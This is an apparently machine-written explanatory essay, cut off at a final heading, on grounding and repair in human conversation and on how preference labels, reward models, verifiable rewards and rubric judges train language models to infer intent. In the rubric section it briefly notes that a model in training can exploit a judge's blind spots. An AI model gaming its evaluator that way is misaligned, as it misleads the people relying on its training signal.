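# What conversational repair and grounding teach about learning human intent

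## What are grounding, repair and preference labels?

People who talk to each other keep checking that the other person has understood, and they fix misunderstandings. Psychologists call the checking grounding, and researchers who study conversation call the fixing repair. Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn part of what people want from preference labels, which are people's ratings of finished responses or choices between two of them. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like those people rated highly or chose. Preference labels work for almost any kind of request, but the person giving one can't check what the request meant or correct a misunderstanding.

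A manager sends a colleague a twenty-page report with the message "make this report shorter". The manager could want whole sections cut, or every section kept and only the sentences tightened. The message fits both readings, which would lead to very different documents.

The colleague can find out what the manager meant in several ways. She may already know that the report is going to a board that reads ten pages at most, in which case she has to cut sections, because tightening the wording won't get twenty pages down to ten. She can ask whether to cut sections or just tighten the wording. She can tighten the first two pages and send them to the manager to check. If she guesses wrong and drops the background section, the manager can write back "no, I meant the wording", and she has lost an afternoon.

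Suppose an annotator, whose job is to judge model responses, sees the same message with two finished drafts. Draft A is missing three sections, while draft B keeps them all but has leaner sentences. The annotator picks one and, on some forms, also rates how much better it is. They can't ask the manager anything and don't know about the board, so they have to imagine a manager and pick the draft that person would want, or pick the one that reads better, which is quicker. In this case, the record shows that the annotator preferred A to B.

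Intent is what a person wants from a request, including what they leave unsaid. A manager who asks for a shorter report doesn't want every other page deleted, even though that would shorten it. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of someone hammering nails into an expensive coffee table while someone else yells "What are you doing?!?" The person yelling is asking for a reason and also making it fairly clear that the hammering should stop, so the reply "Hammering nails" would answer only the literal question.

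Intent also differs from approval of a result. The manager may read draft A, like it, approve it, and learn in the board meeting that one of the lost sections held the figure everybody is asking about. The approval was sincere, but it was based on what the manager could notice in the time available, and a missing figure is hard to notice. People also often haven't worked out what they want until somebody asks. The question "Cut sections, or just tighten?" may be what makes the manager decide, in which case the manager had no settled intent that anyone could have inferred from the original message.

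### Common ground, grounding and repair

The colleague who knew about the board was drawing on common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation take themselves to share. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe all three as "mutual". For the ten-page limit to be common ground, the manager and the colleague must both know about it, and each must assume that the other knows too. Otherwise the manager could not safely have left it out of the message.

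Common ground has to be maintained, because each new message either becomes part of it or fails to. Grounding is the joint process of establishing that the listener has understood what was said well enough for current purposes. Clark and Brennan reprint an example from an earlier experiment, in which someone holding a photograph of a flower patch is asked how to describe the colour of "this flower". The person points and asks, "You mean this one?", hears a yes, and only then answers that it is off yellow. The question was good English, but the listener couldn't be sure which flower it meant until the other speaker confirmed it. Clark and Brennan stress the difference between uttering words and doing what one meant to do by uttering them, and the manager who typed "make this report shorter" has so far done only the first.

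Grounding can stop once people understand each other "well enough for current purposes". A colleague who plans to spend ten minutes working on a copy of a file can start on a hunch, but she should ask first if she is about to overwrite the only copy.

AI researchers also use "grounding" for linking words to things in the world, as in the "grounded semantics" that Kennington surveys, and for tying a model's answer to source documents. Clark and Brennan use it in a third sense, for two parties making sure they understand each other.

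When grounding reveals a problem, people repair it. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977) use "repair" for the practices by which speakers and listeners deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The trouble source is the stretch of talk that a repair deals with. They chose "repair" over "correction" because many repairs don't correct an error. For example, a speaker who pauses to search for a schoolmate's name has made no mistake. Their recordings also contain some obvious slips that nobody repairs.

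One of those recordings closely resembles the report request. Annie asks which ones are closed and which ones are open, and Zebrach starts pointing out shelters. Annie explains, "I mean on the roads," and Zebrach says "Oh." Annie's question contained no error, but it had two possible readings, which became clear only when Zebrach answered the wrong one. Her correction is an example of third-position repair, in which a speaker corrects a misunderstanding that the listener's reply has revealed. The manager's "no, I meant the wording" is another example.

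The colleague's question, by contrast, is other-initiated repair, in which the listener signals the trouble and the original speaker usually fixes it. In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) counted 2,053 cases in 48.5 hours of informal conversation among family and friends in 12 languages, or about one every 1.4 minutes. The rate is presumably lower in office email, but the figure gives some idea of how much everyday understanding depends on listeners being able to ask for clarification and get it.

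### How preference labels train a model

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. This training is enough for it to produce a shorter report, but doesn't teach it to favour the shorter report that the manager wants. Developers use preference labels in the next stage, called post-training. The classic procedure for using them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

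The developer collects prompts, which are messages like those a user might send, and has the model answer each one more than once. The model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt yields different drafts. Annotators then rate the drafts or choose between them. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to adjust a model themselves, each example contains a prompt, two responses and a mark showing which one is preferred, but not the reason for the choice.

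Annotators can't read everything a model will write, so the developer trains a reward model to score responses in their place. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. Training adjusts it until the responses annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected, using a mathematical assumption about how people choose. It can then score responses that no person has seen. In the last stage, the main model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the main model on the labelled pairs, making the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

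Training called "learning from human feedback" can use human judgement only indirectly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published post-training recipe, produced its final model in an RLHF stage that used prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a chosen and a rejected response. The run used the prompts but not the choices. An existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, gave every reward, so any human judgement behind the scores came earlier, when somebody else built that model. The developers also took points off over-long responses that would otherwise have scored above zero. This penalty applied the same idea of "shorter" to every prompt, with no input from a manager.

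Even where people do the labelling directly, they are often not the people who made the request. Anthropic explains in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical document released with the models in 2026, that it engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. A worker may be judging a reply to a stranger's message, or to one the worker invented for the task. If the message was invented, there is no real report or board meeting for a wrong label to affect.

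Users may supply some of the signal too. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings. A user who clicks a thumbs-up is at least judging an answer to their own question. But the summary does not mention preference labels or indicate how much the company trains on these interactions.

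### What current training adds

Since 2022, developers have added other sources of reward, and for some skills these now matter more than preference labels. *RubricHub* (2026) classes RLHF and DPO as early alignment methods, from the time when developers relied mainly on human preferences.

The largest addition is the automatically checked reward. If a maths problem has a known answer, or a program comes with tests, a computer can decide whether the model succeeded without an annotator. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *PaperGym* (2026) describes it as the dominant post-training method for reasoning. It needs an outcome that a machine can check. A machine can check "Make this report shorter" only roughly, by counting words, and drafts A and B would both pass.

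For requests with no right answer, developers have turned to rubrics. A rubric divides response quality into explicit criteria. A language model acts as the judge, assessing the response on each criterion, and the results are combined into one number. This is a form of AI feedback, in which a model does judging that a person would otherwise do. A model can also produce preference labels by choosing between two drafts. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out a drawback of rubrics, which is that training comes to depend strongly on the quality of the judge. *PaperGym* warns that the model in training can exploit the judge's blind spots.

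A rubric for the report might include "keeps all the findings" or "fits on ten pages". This would improve on a bare record that A beat B, because anyone could read and dispute the standard. But a person or model that writes the criteria without talking to the manager faces the annotator's problem one step earlier, since "keeps every section" is right on one reading of the message and wrong on the other. The written constitution that Anthropic uses, a statement of the values it wants Claude's behaviour to match, has much the same limit. It can set out general values such as helpfulness and honesty, but not the fact that this manager wanted the appendix to stay.

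Preference labels are still used alongside these additions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data and reinforcement learning data among the post-training material, and includes reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback" among its safety measures. Google's (2026) training-data summary for Gemini, dated July, also lists human-preference data. Preference labels probably remain in use because of a trade-off that *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes. Reward models built on preferences apply to almost any task, but they need labels and it can be hard to see what they are rewarding. Checked rewards are reliable, but they only work for tasks that can be checked automatically.

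Preference labels in late 2026 are one source of reward among several. The model card lists what was used but not how much, so their exact share is unknown. They probably matter most where a machine has nothing definite to check, such as tone, emphasis, length, and which reading of a vague request to follow. A colleague given a vague request would have asked what it meant. A label comes after the draft is written, usually from someone who could not have answered that question. What is lost when a label replaces a conversation, and which methods recover it?

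## How do people notice and fix misunderstandings?

When the manager sends "make this report shorter", neither person can tell yet whether the message was understood as meant. Many theories of conversation skip this stage. According to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), some assume that whatever a speaker says joins the common ground automatically, and others assume that it does unless somebody shows signs of trouble. Clark and Schaefer thought both assumptions were wrong about ordinary talk, and they proposed the contribution model to describe what people do instead. Their evidence came from the London-Lund corpus, a large collection of conversations secretly recorded in and around British universities.

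### Presenting and accepting

In the contribution model, communicating something takes two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker offers an utterance to the listener. In the acceptance phase, the listener gives evidence of understanding it, which can take a single nod or several exchanges. The process ends when the pair reach the grounding criterion, meaning that both believe, and think the other believes, that the listener has understood what the speaker meant well enough for current purposes.

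The shared belief matters as much as the understanding. The colleague may have understood exactly what the manager wants, but if the manager doesn't know that, the manager will probably phone to check. Clark and Schaefer compare a contribution to a handshake, since Ann can't shake Bob's hand unless Bob does his part.

For any piece of what a speaker says, they place the listener in one of four states:

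- State 0: the listener didn't notice that the speaker said anything.
- State 1: the listener noticed, but didn't hear it correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard it correctly, but didn't understand what the speaker meant.
- State 3: the listener understood what the speaker meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of one sentence. In an example from Clark and Brennan, Alan asks Barbara "do you and your husband have a car", with an "um" and a stumble before the last word. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". On Clark and Brennan's reading, Barbara is at first in state 3 for the first part of the question and state 2 for the end. She repeats only the words that give her trouble, so Alan learns where the problem is and can assume she understood the rest. Once he has confirmed the phrase, her "no" answers the question and shows him that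 she now takes it as a question.

When Alan finished his sentence, he had uttered a question but not yet asked it, in Clark and Brennan's sense, because he and Barbara still had to settle whether she had understood it as he meant. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks how much Norman "gets off", meaning time off work, and hears "only Friday and Monday". If the answer had been "about six hundred pounds a month", he would have realized from the reply that his question had been misunderstood. In another recording, a speaker asks for a schoolboy's name while his friend is in the middle of a story. The friend carries on about some other pupils, the speaker drops the question, and Clark and Schaefer count it as a failed contribution.

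### Why people want more than silence

Clark and Brennan argue that people who assumed they were understood whenever nobody said "what?" would often accept things with little justification. A listener can be silent without having understood. In the first of the four states, state 0, the listener doesn't complain because she doesn't know there was anything to hear. A listener who has confidently picked the wrong meaning doesn't complain either, and these are arguably the two worst cases.

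Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood. Clark and Schaefer list five kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest: the listener keeps paying attention, starts on a relevant next contribution, says "uh huh" or nods, demonstrates what she has understood (for instance, by paraphrasing it), or repeats the words exactly. The order is only rough because the value of repetition depends on what is repeated. Repeating a telephone number is nearly all the evidence a speaker needs, but a colleague who repeats "make this report shorter" shows only that she has read the request. Replying "So you want sections cut" would give the manager much better evidence of what she understood.

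People vary the evidence of understanding they give and expect with the channel and the stakes. In an analysis of the London-Lund recordings that Clark and Schaefer cite, questioners acknowledged an answer with something like "m" 36% of the time face to face and 50% of the time on the telephone, where the other person can't see a nod. Callers to directory enquiries expect strong evidence, because a name or number that is nearly right is useless. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) point out in *Referring as a collaborative process* that evidence of understanding can mislead, because a listener who carries on as if she understood may be mistaken or pretending.

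If every utterance needs positive evidence of understanding, then "uh huh" needs it too, and it seems two people could go on acknowledging each other forever. Clark and Schaefer answer that people expect each round of evidence to be weaker than the last. For example, when someone reads out a book number, "F six two", the other person repeats it, the first says "yes", and the second says "thanks very much". The sequence soon reaches the weakest kinds of evidence, continued attention and the next relevant turn. Clark and Brennan explain that it can stop there because neither kind adds an utterance just to signal understanding. The next turn also needs to be accepted, but it would have been part of the conversation anyway.

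### Who starts a repair and who finishes it

Sometimes the evidence shows that something has gone wrong. Clark and Schaefer adopted existing findings about repair, mostly from Schegloff and colleagues, who had distinguished who starts a repair from who completes it. The word "correction" obscures that distinction. Either person can start or complete a repair, and the recordings contain all four combinations.

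A speaker who says "this year I mean this quarter" both starts and finishes the repair. When Dan says that Al is here today, Roger asks "He is?" and Dan changes it to "Well he was", so the listener starts the repair and the speaker finishes it. A speaker who can remember only the surname Watts starts a repair by searching aloud for the first name, and the listener finishes it by supplying "Dan Watts". When somebody describes a group as "playing around" and the listener corrects this to "fooling around", the listener both starts and finishes the repair.

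Speakers complete far more repairs than listeners do, mainly because of the order in which the chances to repair arise. The speaker can fix a problem mid-sentence or in the short pause afterwards, before the listener gets a turn. Listeners mostly use that turn to point out the problem and let the speaker fix it. If the listener doesn't notice a problem and simply replies, the speaker has another chance after the reply.

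Listeners also hold back corrections even when they plainly know the answer. In one recording of three children playing water tag, Steven has to count to ten and goes from six to "eleven eight nine ten". Susan waits until he has finished and asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake. Nancy asks, "Eleven?" Steven then says "Seven, eight, nine, ten" without being told the number, and Susan tells him that's better.

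Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. By "preference" they mean a regularity in how turns are organised, not what speakers want, so the term is unrelated to the "preference" in "preference labels". Their explanation, which isn't really about politeness, is that a listener who understands a sentence well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to reply, and usually replies instead. When listeners do correct, they tend to soften the correction into a question. For example, when one speaker complains that single beds are "awfully thin" to sleep on, another asks, "Y'mean narrow?"

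The 1977 paper supports all this with dozens of excerpts but no counts. Its claim that self-correction is far more common is based on what is apparent even on casual inspection. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus*, Moerman checked the analysis against conversations in three Tai dialects and found repair organised in the same way, which makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to English.

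### How listeners point at the trouble

Dingemanse and colleagues later counted how often listeners start repairs in 12 languages. These languages belong to eight families on five continents, and include Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language spoken in Ghana. After one such repair, the next nearly always began within about four minutes.

Listeners signal trouble in one of three ways in 92% of the cases. They can make an open request, such as "Huh?", which indicates only that there is a problem. They can make a restricted request, such as "Who?", which points to one part of what the speaker said. Or they can make a restricted offer, in which they propose an interpretation and ask whether it is right.

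| Type of signal | Example | Average length in characters | What the speaker usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | Says it again |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 | Repeats or clarifies that part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | Confirms it |

The colleague with the report has the same three options: "Sorry?", "Shorter how?" and "Cut whole sections?" Each successive question shifts more of the work of clarifying the request from the manager to her.

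Dingemanse and colleagues argue that listeners choose the most specific repair signal they can manage, rather than always saying "Huh?" and leaving the other person to sort out the problem, as a selfish listener would. Their best evidence is how the use of open requests, such as "Huh?", varies with the situation. They estimate that listeners who start a repair use an open request 39% of the time when there is no obvious obstacle to hearing, 78% when there is noise, and 76% when people are talking over each other or the listener is busy with something else. If a first signal doesn't clear up the problem, the listener seldom uses an open request for the next one.

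A 39% rate of "huh?" when nothing obvious was in the way is high if people supposedly do as much of the repair work as they can. Some of it must come from trouble the coding didn't capture, such as mumbling or a wandering mind, and some may come from laziness or rank. In *On the division of labor in the maintenance of intersubjectivity*, Sidnell and Vũ (2024) studied 96 repairs among friends and colleagues in Hanoi cafés and restaurants. Vietnamese speakers mark who is senior every time they choose a word for "you" or "I". Senior speakers regularly used the equivalent of "huh?", while juniors rarely did and tended to repeat what the senior had said and ask for confirmation. The sample is small, with 19 people in five recordings, and the use of "you mean X?" showed no clear difference by rank. Still, the study suggests that people choose their signals by what they can expect of each other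 as well as by how much they heard.

Repair is also brief. Dingemanse and colleagues compared the length of the turn that caused the trouble with the combined length of the signal and the fix, and found that the original turn was about 1.2 times as long. Repair can be this short because it targets the specific problem. "Who?" and a name are enough when the listener has caught everything else.

In *On the Means for Clarification in Dialogue*, Purver, Ginzburg and Healey searched about 150,000 words of dialogue from the British National Corpus for clarification requests, counting every "pardon?" and "eh?" as one. These requests made up just under 4% of sentences in everyday conversation, and just under 3% when lessons, meetings and other formal settings were included. One expert did all the tagging, so nobody knows yet how closely a second expert would have agreed.

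This figure is a share of sentences, so it can't be compared directly with the 12-language rate of one repair every 1.4 minutes, which includes time when people eat, play games or say nothing. A share of turns would be different again, because a turn can contain several sentences. The everyday British figure would match the 12-language rate if people spoke eighteen or nineteen sentences a minute. That is brisk but possible for short, chatty sentences, so the two studies don't obviously conflict.

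Purver and colleagues also sorted the requests by what the listener wanted to know, which the wording often doesn't make clear. When George mentions a piece of spunyarn, his listener asks "Spunyarn?" George mistakes this for a check on the word and says "Spunyarn, yes". The listener has to ask again, "What's spunyarn?", and learns that it is a kind of tarred rope. Purver and colleagues imagine a worse case with a computer booking system. The system asks whether a caller wants to travel via Paris or Amsterdam. The caller says "Paris?" to ask about that route, and the system posts a ticket via Paris.

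### Catching a misunderstanding after the reply

None of these signals helps a listener who mistakenly thinks she has understood, because she sees no problem and simply replies. Schegloff (1992), in *Repair after Next Turn*, explains why her reply usually reveals the misunderstanding. People show how they understood what came before when they reply, even if they are only trying to answer. For example, replying "Fine" to "How are you?" shows that the listener thought the other person had finished, heard a question, and judged that it called for a routine answer.

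In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks who evaluates a property, and a woman names the building society's surveyor. He replies, "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market", and she gives a different answer. Her first answer was sensible, and it was his only evidence that she had misunderstood "evaluates".

Schegloff found that third-position repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker usually opens with "no". If the listener mistook the original remark for a complaint and apologised or made an excuse, the speaker accepts that next. The speaker then rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean the shelters") and finally makes the repair itself, commonly starting with "I mean". The repair may contrast the two readings, reword the original, explain it, or offer specific possibilities. For example, when a radio host gets nowhere by asking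 a caller with a fear of bridges what she is afraid of, the host asks whether she thinks she will drive off the edge.

The speaker is clarifying their own earlier words, although the "no" can sound like disagreement. When the speaker also names the wrong reading, the listener learns both what she misunderstood and what the speaker meant.

Third-position repair comes after whichever turn shows how the listener understood the original, which can be later than the third turn. In one call, a fire dispatcher asks for the house number, and the caller says he has no phone. The dispatcher says "Sir?", and the caller repeats that he has no phone at all before the dispatcher explains that he meant the house number. In one radio call-in programme, the repair came more than a page of transcript after the original turn.

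Very occasionally, the listener is the one who notices the misunderstanding. Marty, a visiting researcher, asks the receptionist, Loes, whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one", she says, realizing that he wants to be given a calendar, not to look at hers. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair and warns that he has only a handful of cases, because people notice most misunderstandings earlier.

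Schegloff calls repair after the reply "the last structurally provided defense" of shared understanding, but it works only if the reply reveals the misunderstanding. If the colleague answers "Will do", her reply fits either kind of shortening, and the manager has nothing to correct until the finished draft arrives. Schegloff also notes that speakers sometimes can't see how anyone could have misunderstood them. In *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, Ekberg uses a single case, which he describes as rare, to show that trouble can get past all these chances for repair. It is hard to know how rare such cases are, because recordings don't show misunderstandings that nobody notices.

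### Sharing the work

Clark and Brennan give three reasons why speakers often don't make themselves fully understood the first time, and so need this checking. Speakers are short of time, they make slips, and sometimes they can't know what the listener needs to hear. Clark and Brennan therefore replace an older principle of least effort, under which speakers should say something brief that the listener will fully understand, with the principle of least collaborative effort. It holds that people try to minimise the total work both of them do, from the start of a contribution until they have both accepted it.

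This explains much of what Schegloff and colleagues and Dingemanse and colleagues observed. Speakers fix their own slips because a listener's help would take extra turns. A listener who says "Who?" makes a little more effort than one who says "Huh?" and saves the speaker from repeating everything. It also makes the manager's vague message look less careless. Setting out every requirement might take ten minutes, while answering "Cut sections, or just tighten?" takes ten seconds, though this saves time only if the colleague can ask.

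The effort can also help later, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs showed with eight pairs of Stanford students. The students in each pair sat on either side of an opaque screen with identical sets of 12 cards. Each card showed a tangram, an abstract figure made from seven simple shapes that looks faintly like a person or an animal. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange hers the same way. Both could talk as much as they liked. The pairs did this six times with the same figures in new orders, and misplaced only 2% of the cards.

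In the first round, directors used an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure. By the sixth, they used eight words and about one turn. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, shortened this in the next rounds, and from the fourth onwards said just "the ice skater". Early on, matchers often helped build the description. When one director described a person putting a shoe on, the matcher asked "Putting a shoe on?" and the director added that the figure was facing left and seemed to be sitting down. The simplest exchange, in which the director names the figure and the matcher says "okay", rose from 18% of placements in the first round to 84% in the last.

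Part of this can be explained by the number of cards left. As a round goes on, the matcher has fewer to choose from, so a shorter description will do. That alone should shorten descriptions by the same amount in every round, but directors dropped about 4.6 words from one card to the next in the first round and 0.4 in the sixth. An eight-word description has less room to shrink, but even as a share of the average length, the drop falls by about half, from roughly 11% per card to 5%. By the last round, the pair seem to have been relying on names they had already settled.

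Practice is harder to rule out. Directors may have got better at describing tangrams regardless of who was listening. Every matcher in this study could reply, so separating the effect of practice from the effect of those replies takes experiments that restrict them. Either way, the pair ended up with a shorthand that depended on their shared history. Someone who joined them in the sixth round wouldn't know which tangram "the ice skater" referred to.

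### What a learner could copy

A language model working from typed messages can't see the manager's face or hear a hesitation, but four of these habits need only text. It can ask about the specific part of the request that is unclear, instead of just saying that the request is unclear. It can offer a candidate reading, such as "Cut the background section?", so that the manager only has to say yes or no. It can show its understanding early, perhaps by sending back two shortened pages before it starts on the other eighteen. And it can leave room for correction by saving the result as a new file, so that the original is still intact if the manager replies, "No, I meant the wording."

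The first two work only if the learner has noticed that something is unclear. A learner with only those two might ask excellent questions about every doubt it had and still polish sentences in a report that needed to lose ten pages, because it never doubted what "shorter" meant. Showing its understanding and leaving room for correction would catch that mistake, provided the manager looks at the two pages. Offering a candidate carries a small risk. A busy manager may agree to cut the background section just because the learner mentioned it, which an open question would have avoided.

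A learner may also need to be corrected outright, which people rarely do to their equals. Schegloff and colleagues noticed that adults seem to correct children this way more often than they correct each other, and suspected that the same is true for people of any age who are not yet competent at something. They offered this tentatively, based on passing observation and a little recorded material. They thought such correction was temporary, ending when the learner can catch and correct their own mistakes.

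## What happens when listeners cannot respond?

Every matcher in Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's tangram game could reply, so the game can't show how much the replies helped. Other psychologists have tested this by limiting or removing the listener's replies and measuring how much worse people do.

### Building from a recording

Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, asked pairs of Stanford students to copy 10 models made of large Lego blocks. One student, the director, had the finished model and told the other, the builder, how to put a copy together. Each model had six to eight blocks and didn't look like a bridge or an animal, so the director couldn't describe it just by naming it.

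In 14 pairs, the director could watch the builder's hands and blocks while they talked. Another 14 pairs could talk just as freely, but a low barrier hid the blocks from the director. The last 10 directors spoke into a tape recorder, knowing that a builder would work from the tape a week later. The builders could stop and rewind the tape as often as they liked.

| | Talking, blocks visible | Talking, blocks hidden | Tape only |
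|---|---|---|---|
| Time per model | 90 seconds | 183 or 194 seconds | 274 seconds to record, 245 to build |
| Models with a mistake | 4% | 5% | 39% |
| Blocks wrong | 0.6% | 0.8% | 12.5% |

(Clark and Krych give 194 seconds for the hidden blocks in one comparison and 183 in another.)

Hiding the blocks from the director doubled the time pairs took but hardly affected accuracy, because they talked more, using 450 words per model instead of 213. On the one model that Clark and Krych timed in detail, these pairs spent 21% of their time checking that blocks were in the right place, compared with 5% when the director could see the blocks. Builders whose blocks were visible often asked questions without speaking, by holding a block just above the spot where they thought it belonged and waiting for a yes or no. Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference.

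Removing replies altogether did far more damage. The best taped pair was only as accurate as the worst pair who talked across the barrier. Taped directors and builders also spent more time, nearly nine minutes combined on each model, compared with about six (three each) for pairs who talked across the barrier.

Most of the fault seems to lie in the instructions. The builder who used one tape got all 10 models wrong, and when Clark and Krych gave the same tape to a second builder, he got nine wrong. That is only one tape, but it fits other evidence that speakers are poor judges of their own clarity. *Interaction in dialogue* (Catchpole, 2006), a thesis that reviews this research, describes an experiment by Keysar and Henly in which people spoke ambiguous sentences and tried to make the meaning clear through intonation. They overestimated how often they succeeded. A director who sees the builder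 reach for the wrong block learns about the problem at once, but a director recording alone may never find out.

After each model, the experimenter showed the talking pairs any mistakes they had made, which probably widened the gap. The taped directors recorded all 10 sets of instructions without learning how any had turned out. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of lacking the builder's replies from the effect of lacking feedback on earlier models.

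### Hearing every word without taking part

The taped builders couldn't ask questions, and they also got worse instructions because their directors had nobody to adapt to. Schober and Clark's 1989 experiment separates these two disadvantages. As Catchpole describes it, they set up a tangram game much like the earlier one but let a second person listen in and try to arrange the same figures. This overhearer heard everything the matcher heard but couldn't say anything, and the matchers tended to do better.

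The difference makes sense if people talk until they have grounded what they say. The director and the matcher work on a description until the matcher has understood it, and then they move on, even if the overhearer hasn't. A confused overhearer can't ask for clarification, and gets it only if the matcher is confused by the same thing and asks. An annotator reading a stranger's request is in a similar position.

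Outsiders can still understand a good deal. Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, showed newcomers transcripts of tangram games that groups had played by online text chat, and asked which of 12 figures each description referred to. In the first such test, the newcomers were right 62% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing. The original players had done better, but a figure that one group calls "the ice skater" presumably looks a little like one to other people too.

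These newcomers were also handicapped by seeing the transcripts in random order and without the rest of the game. Boyce and colleagues note that Schober and Clark's overhearers also did better if they listened from the start than if they joined in the third round. In a second test, newcomers found descriptions from the last round somewhat harder than those from the first, as expected if groups develop a private shorthand. The effect was weaker for games in which the matchers could answer only with one of four emoji, perhaps because those groups had less chance to settle on names of their own.

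Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's directors may have shortened their descriptions partly because they got better at describing tangrams. Krauss and Weinheimer had tested a similar idea in 1966 by asking people to describe the same pictures repeatedly, with or without feedback. In Catchpole's account, the descriptions got shorter either way, but they shrank most when the speakers heard from their partners and also learned that the partners were succeeding. Practice therefore explains some of the shortening, and the listener's replies add to it.

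In a 1982 experiment by Kraut, Lewis and Swezey, people watched a film and then described its plot to a listener who could respond freely, in single words, or not at all. The more the listener could respond, the better the description was. Listeners who could respond freely were also better at retelling the story and answering questions about it.

The speakers didn't know about the restrictions, which Catchpole points out is a serious flaw. The experimenters had disconnected some of the listeners' microphones, so a speaker who heard nothing might have taken the silence for confusion and repeated everything, or taken it for understanding and rushed. They also told the unrestricted listeners to be as responsive as possible, which would make most people listen harder. A later experiment by Bavelas, Coates and Johnson has the first of these problems too. People told stories about their own near-accidents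 less well to listeners who were busy counting the letter "t" and therefore said "wow" and "oh no" less often, but the speakers had no idea why their listeners were so unresponsive. Clark and Krych's taped directors at least knew that nobody was there, so the Lego experiment is the better guide to what people lose without replies.

### What each medium makes expensive

Speakers seldom lose a listener's replies completely. More often, talking by phone or typing makes some kinds of reply slower or impossible. Clark and Brennan list eight "constraints", properties of a medium that affect grounding, and use them to compare seven media.

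| Constraint | Meaning | Media that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Copresence | Both people are in the same surroundings | Face to face |
| Visibility | They can see each other | Face to face, video |
| Audibility | They communicate by speaking | Face to face, video, telephone, answering machine |
| Cotemporality | One receives a message at roughly the time the other produces it | Face to face, video, telephone, keyboard chat |
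| Simultaneity | Both can send and receive at once | Face to face, video, telephone |
| Sequentiality | Their turns stay in order | Face to face, video, telephone, keyboard chat |
| Reviewability | They can go back over earlier messages | Keyboard chat, answering machine, email, letters |
| Revisability | The sender can change a message before the other sees it | Email, letters |

"Constraint" is a slightly odd name, since each is something a medium offers. No medium in the table offers all eight, and face-to-face conversation lacks the last two.

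When a medium lacks one of these properties, some ways of grounding become harder. Clark and Brennan describe 11 costs of grounding, and four matter most here. Formulation cost is the effort of working out what to say. Delay cost is the trouble caused by making the other person wait. Speaker change cost is the effort of handing over the turn, and fault cost is the harm a mistake does.

In face-to-face conversation, a person who pauses too long may seem to have finished or dropped out, so speakers start before they have quite worked out their sentence. They can do this because the listener can immediately take over and clear up any problem. In email, delay does almost no harm, so the manager can rewrite "make this report shorter" three times before sending it. But changing speakers is a little like starting a new conversation. Mistakes also look worse, because the sender had a chance to fix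 them, and the damage is harder to undo.

The sensible way to make a repair therefore depends on the medium. If the colleague sits next to the manager, she can ask "Shorter how?" and then ask again if the answer doesn't help. By email, she might wait all afternoon for each answer. She would do better to send all her questions together, with her best guess at each answer, so that one reply can settle everything. She could also phone the manager, since switching to another medium can be the easiest way to make a repair.

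Email also makes silence harder to interpret. If the manager hears nothing, the colleague may not have received, read, or understood the message, or may have chosen not to answer, as Clark and Brennan note. The manager might not find out why until the deadline.

Clark and Brennan illustrate how the effort of communicating affects grounding with a study by Cohen, in which tutors explained how to assemble a pump. Over the telephone, a tutor would mention "a little plastic blue cap", wait for the student's "Yep", and only then explain where to put it. Over a keyboard, tutors identified the part and gave the instruction in one message, so a student who had picked up the wrong cap would find out only after trying to screw it on. Clark and Brennan therefore expected more misunderstandings over the keyboard, but they inferred this from the effort each medium requires and gave no error counts.

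Other experiments support parts of the account. Chapanis and Overbey (1974) had 16 pairs of students solve practical problems by voice or typewriter. Voice was much faster and much wordier, as one would expect if typing a word takes more effort than saying it. Catchpole reports that Krauss and three colleagues ran a picture-describing task over an audio link and, in half the trials, made each person wait one second before replying. People used more words when they had to wait, though not if they could see each other on a monitor.

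A typed exchange with an AI assistant is most like keyboard chat. The turns stay in order, both sides can refer back to them, and the user can reword a message before sending it. Because the assistant answers within seconds, it can ask a short question with little interruption. An AI agent that works alone for several hours is more like a colleague on email. If it stops to ask something after the user has gone home, the work may wait until morning. Asking at the start causes much less delay, provided the agent can already tell what it will need to know.

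### When people could respond but don't

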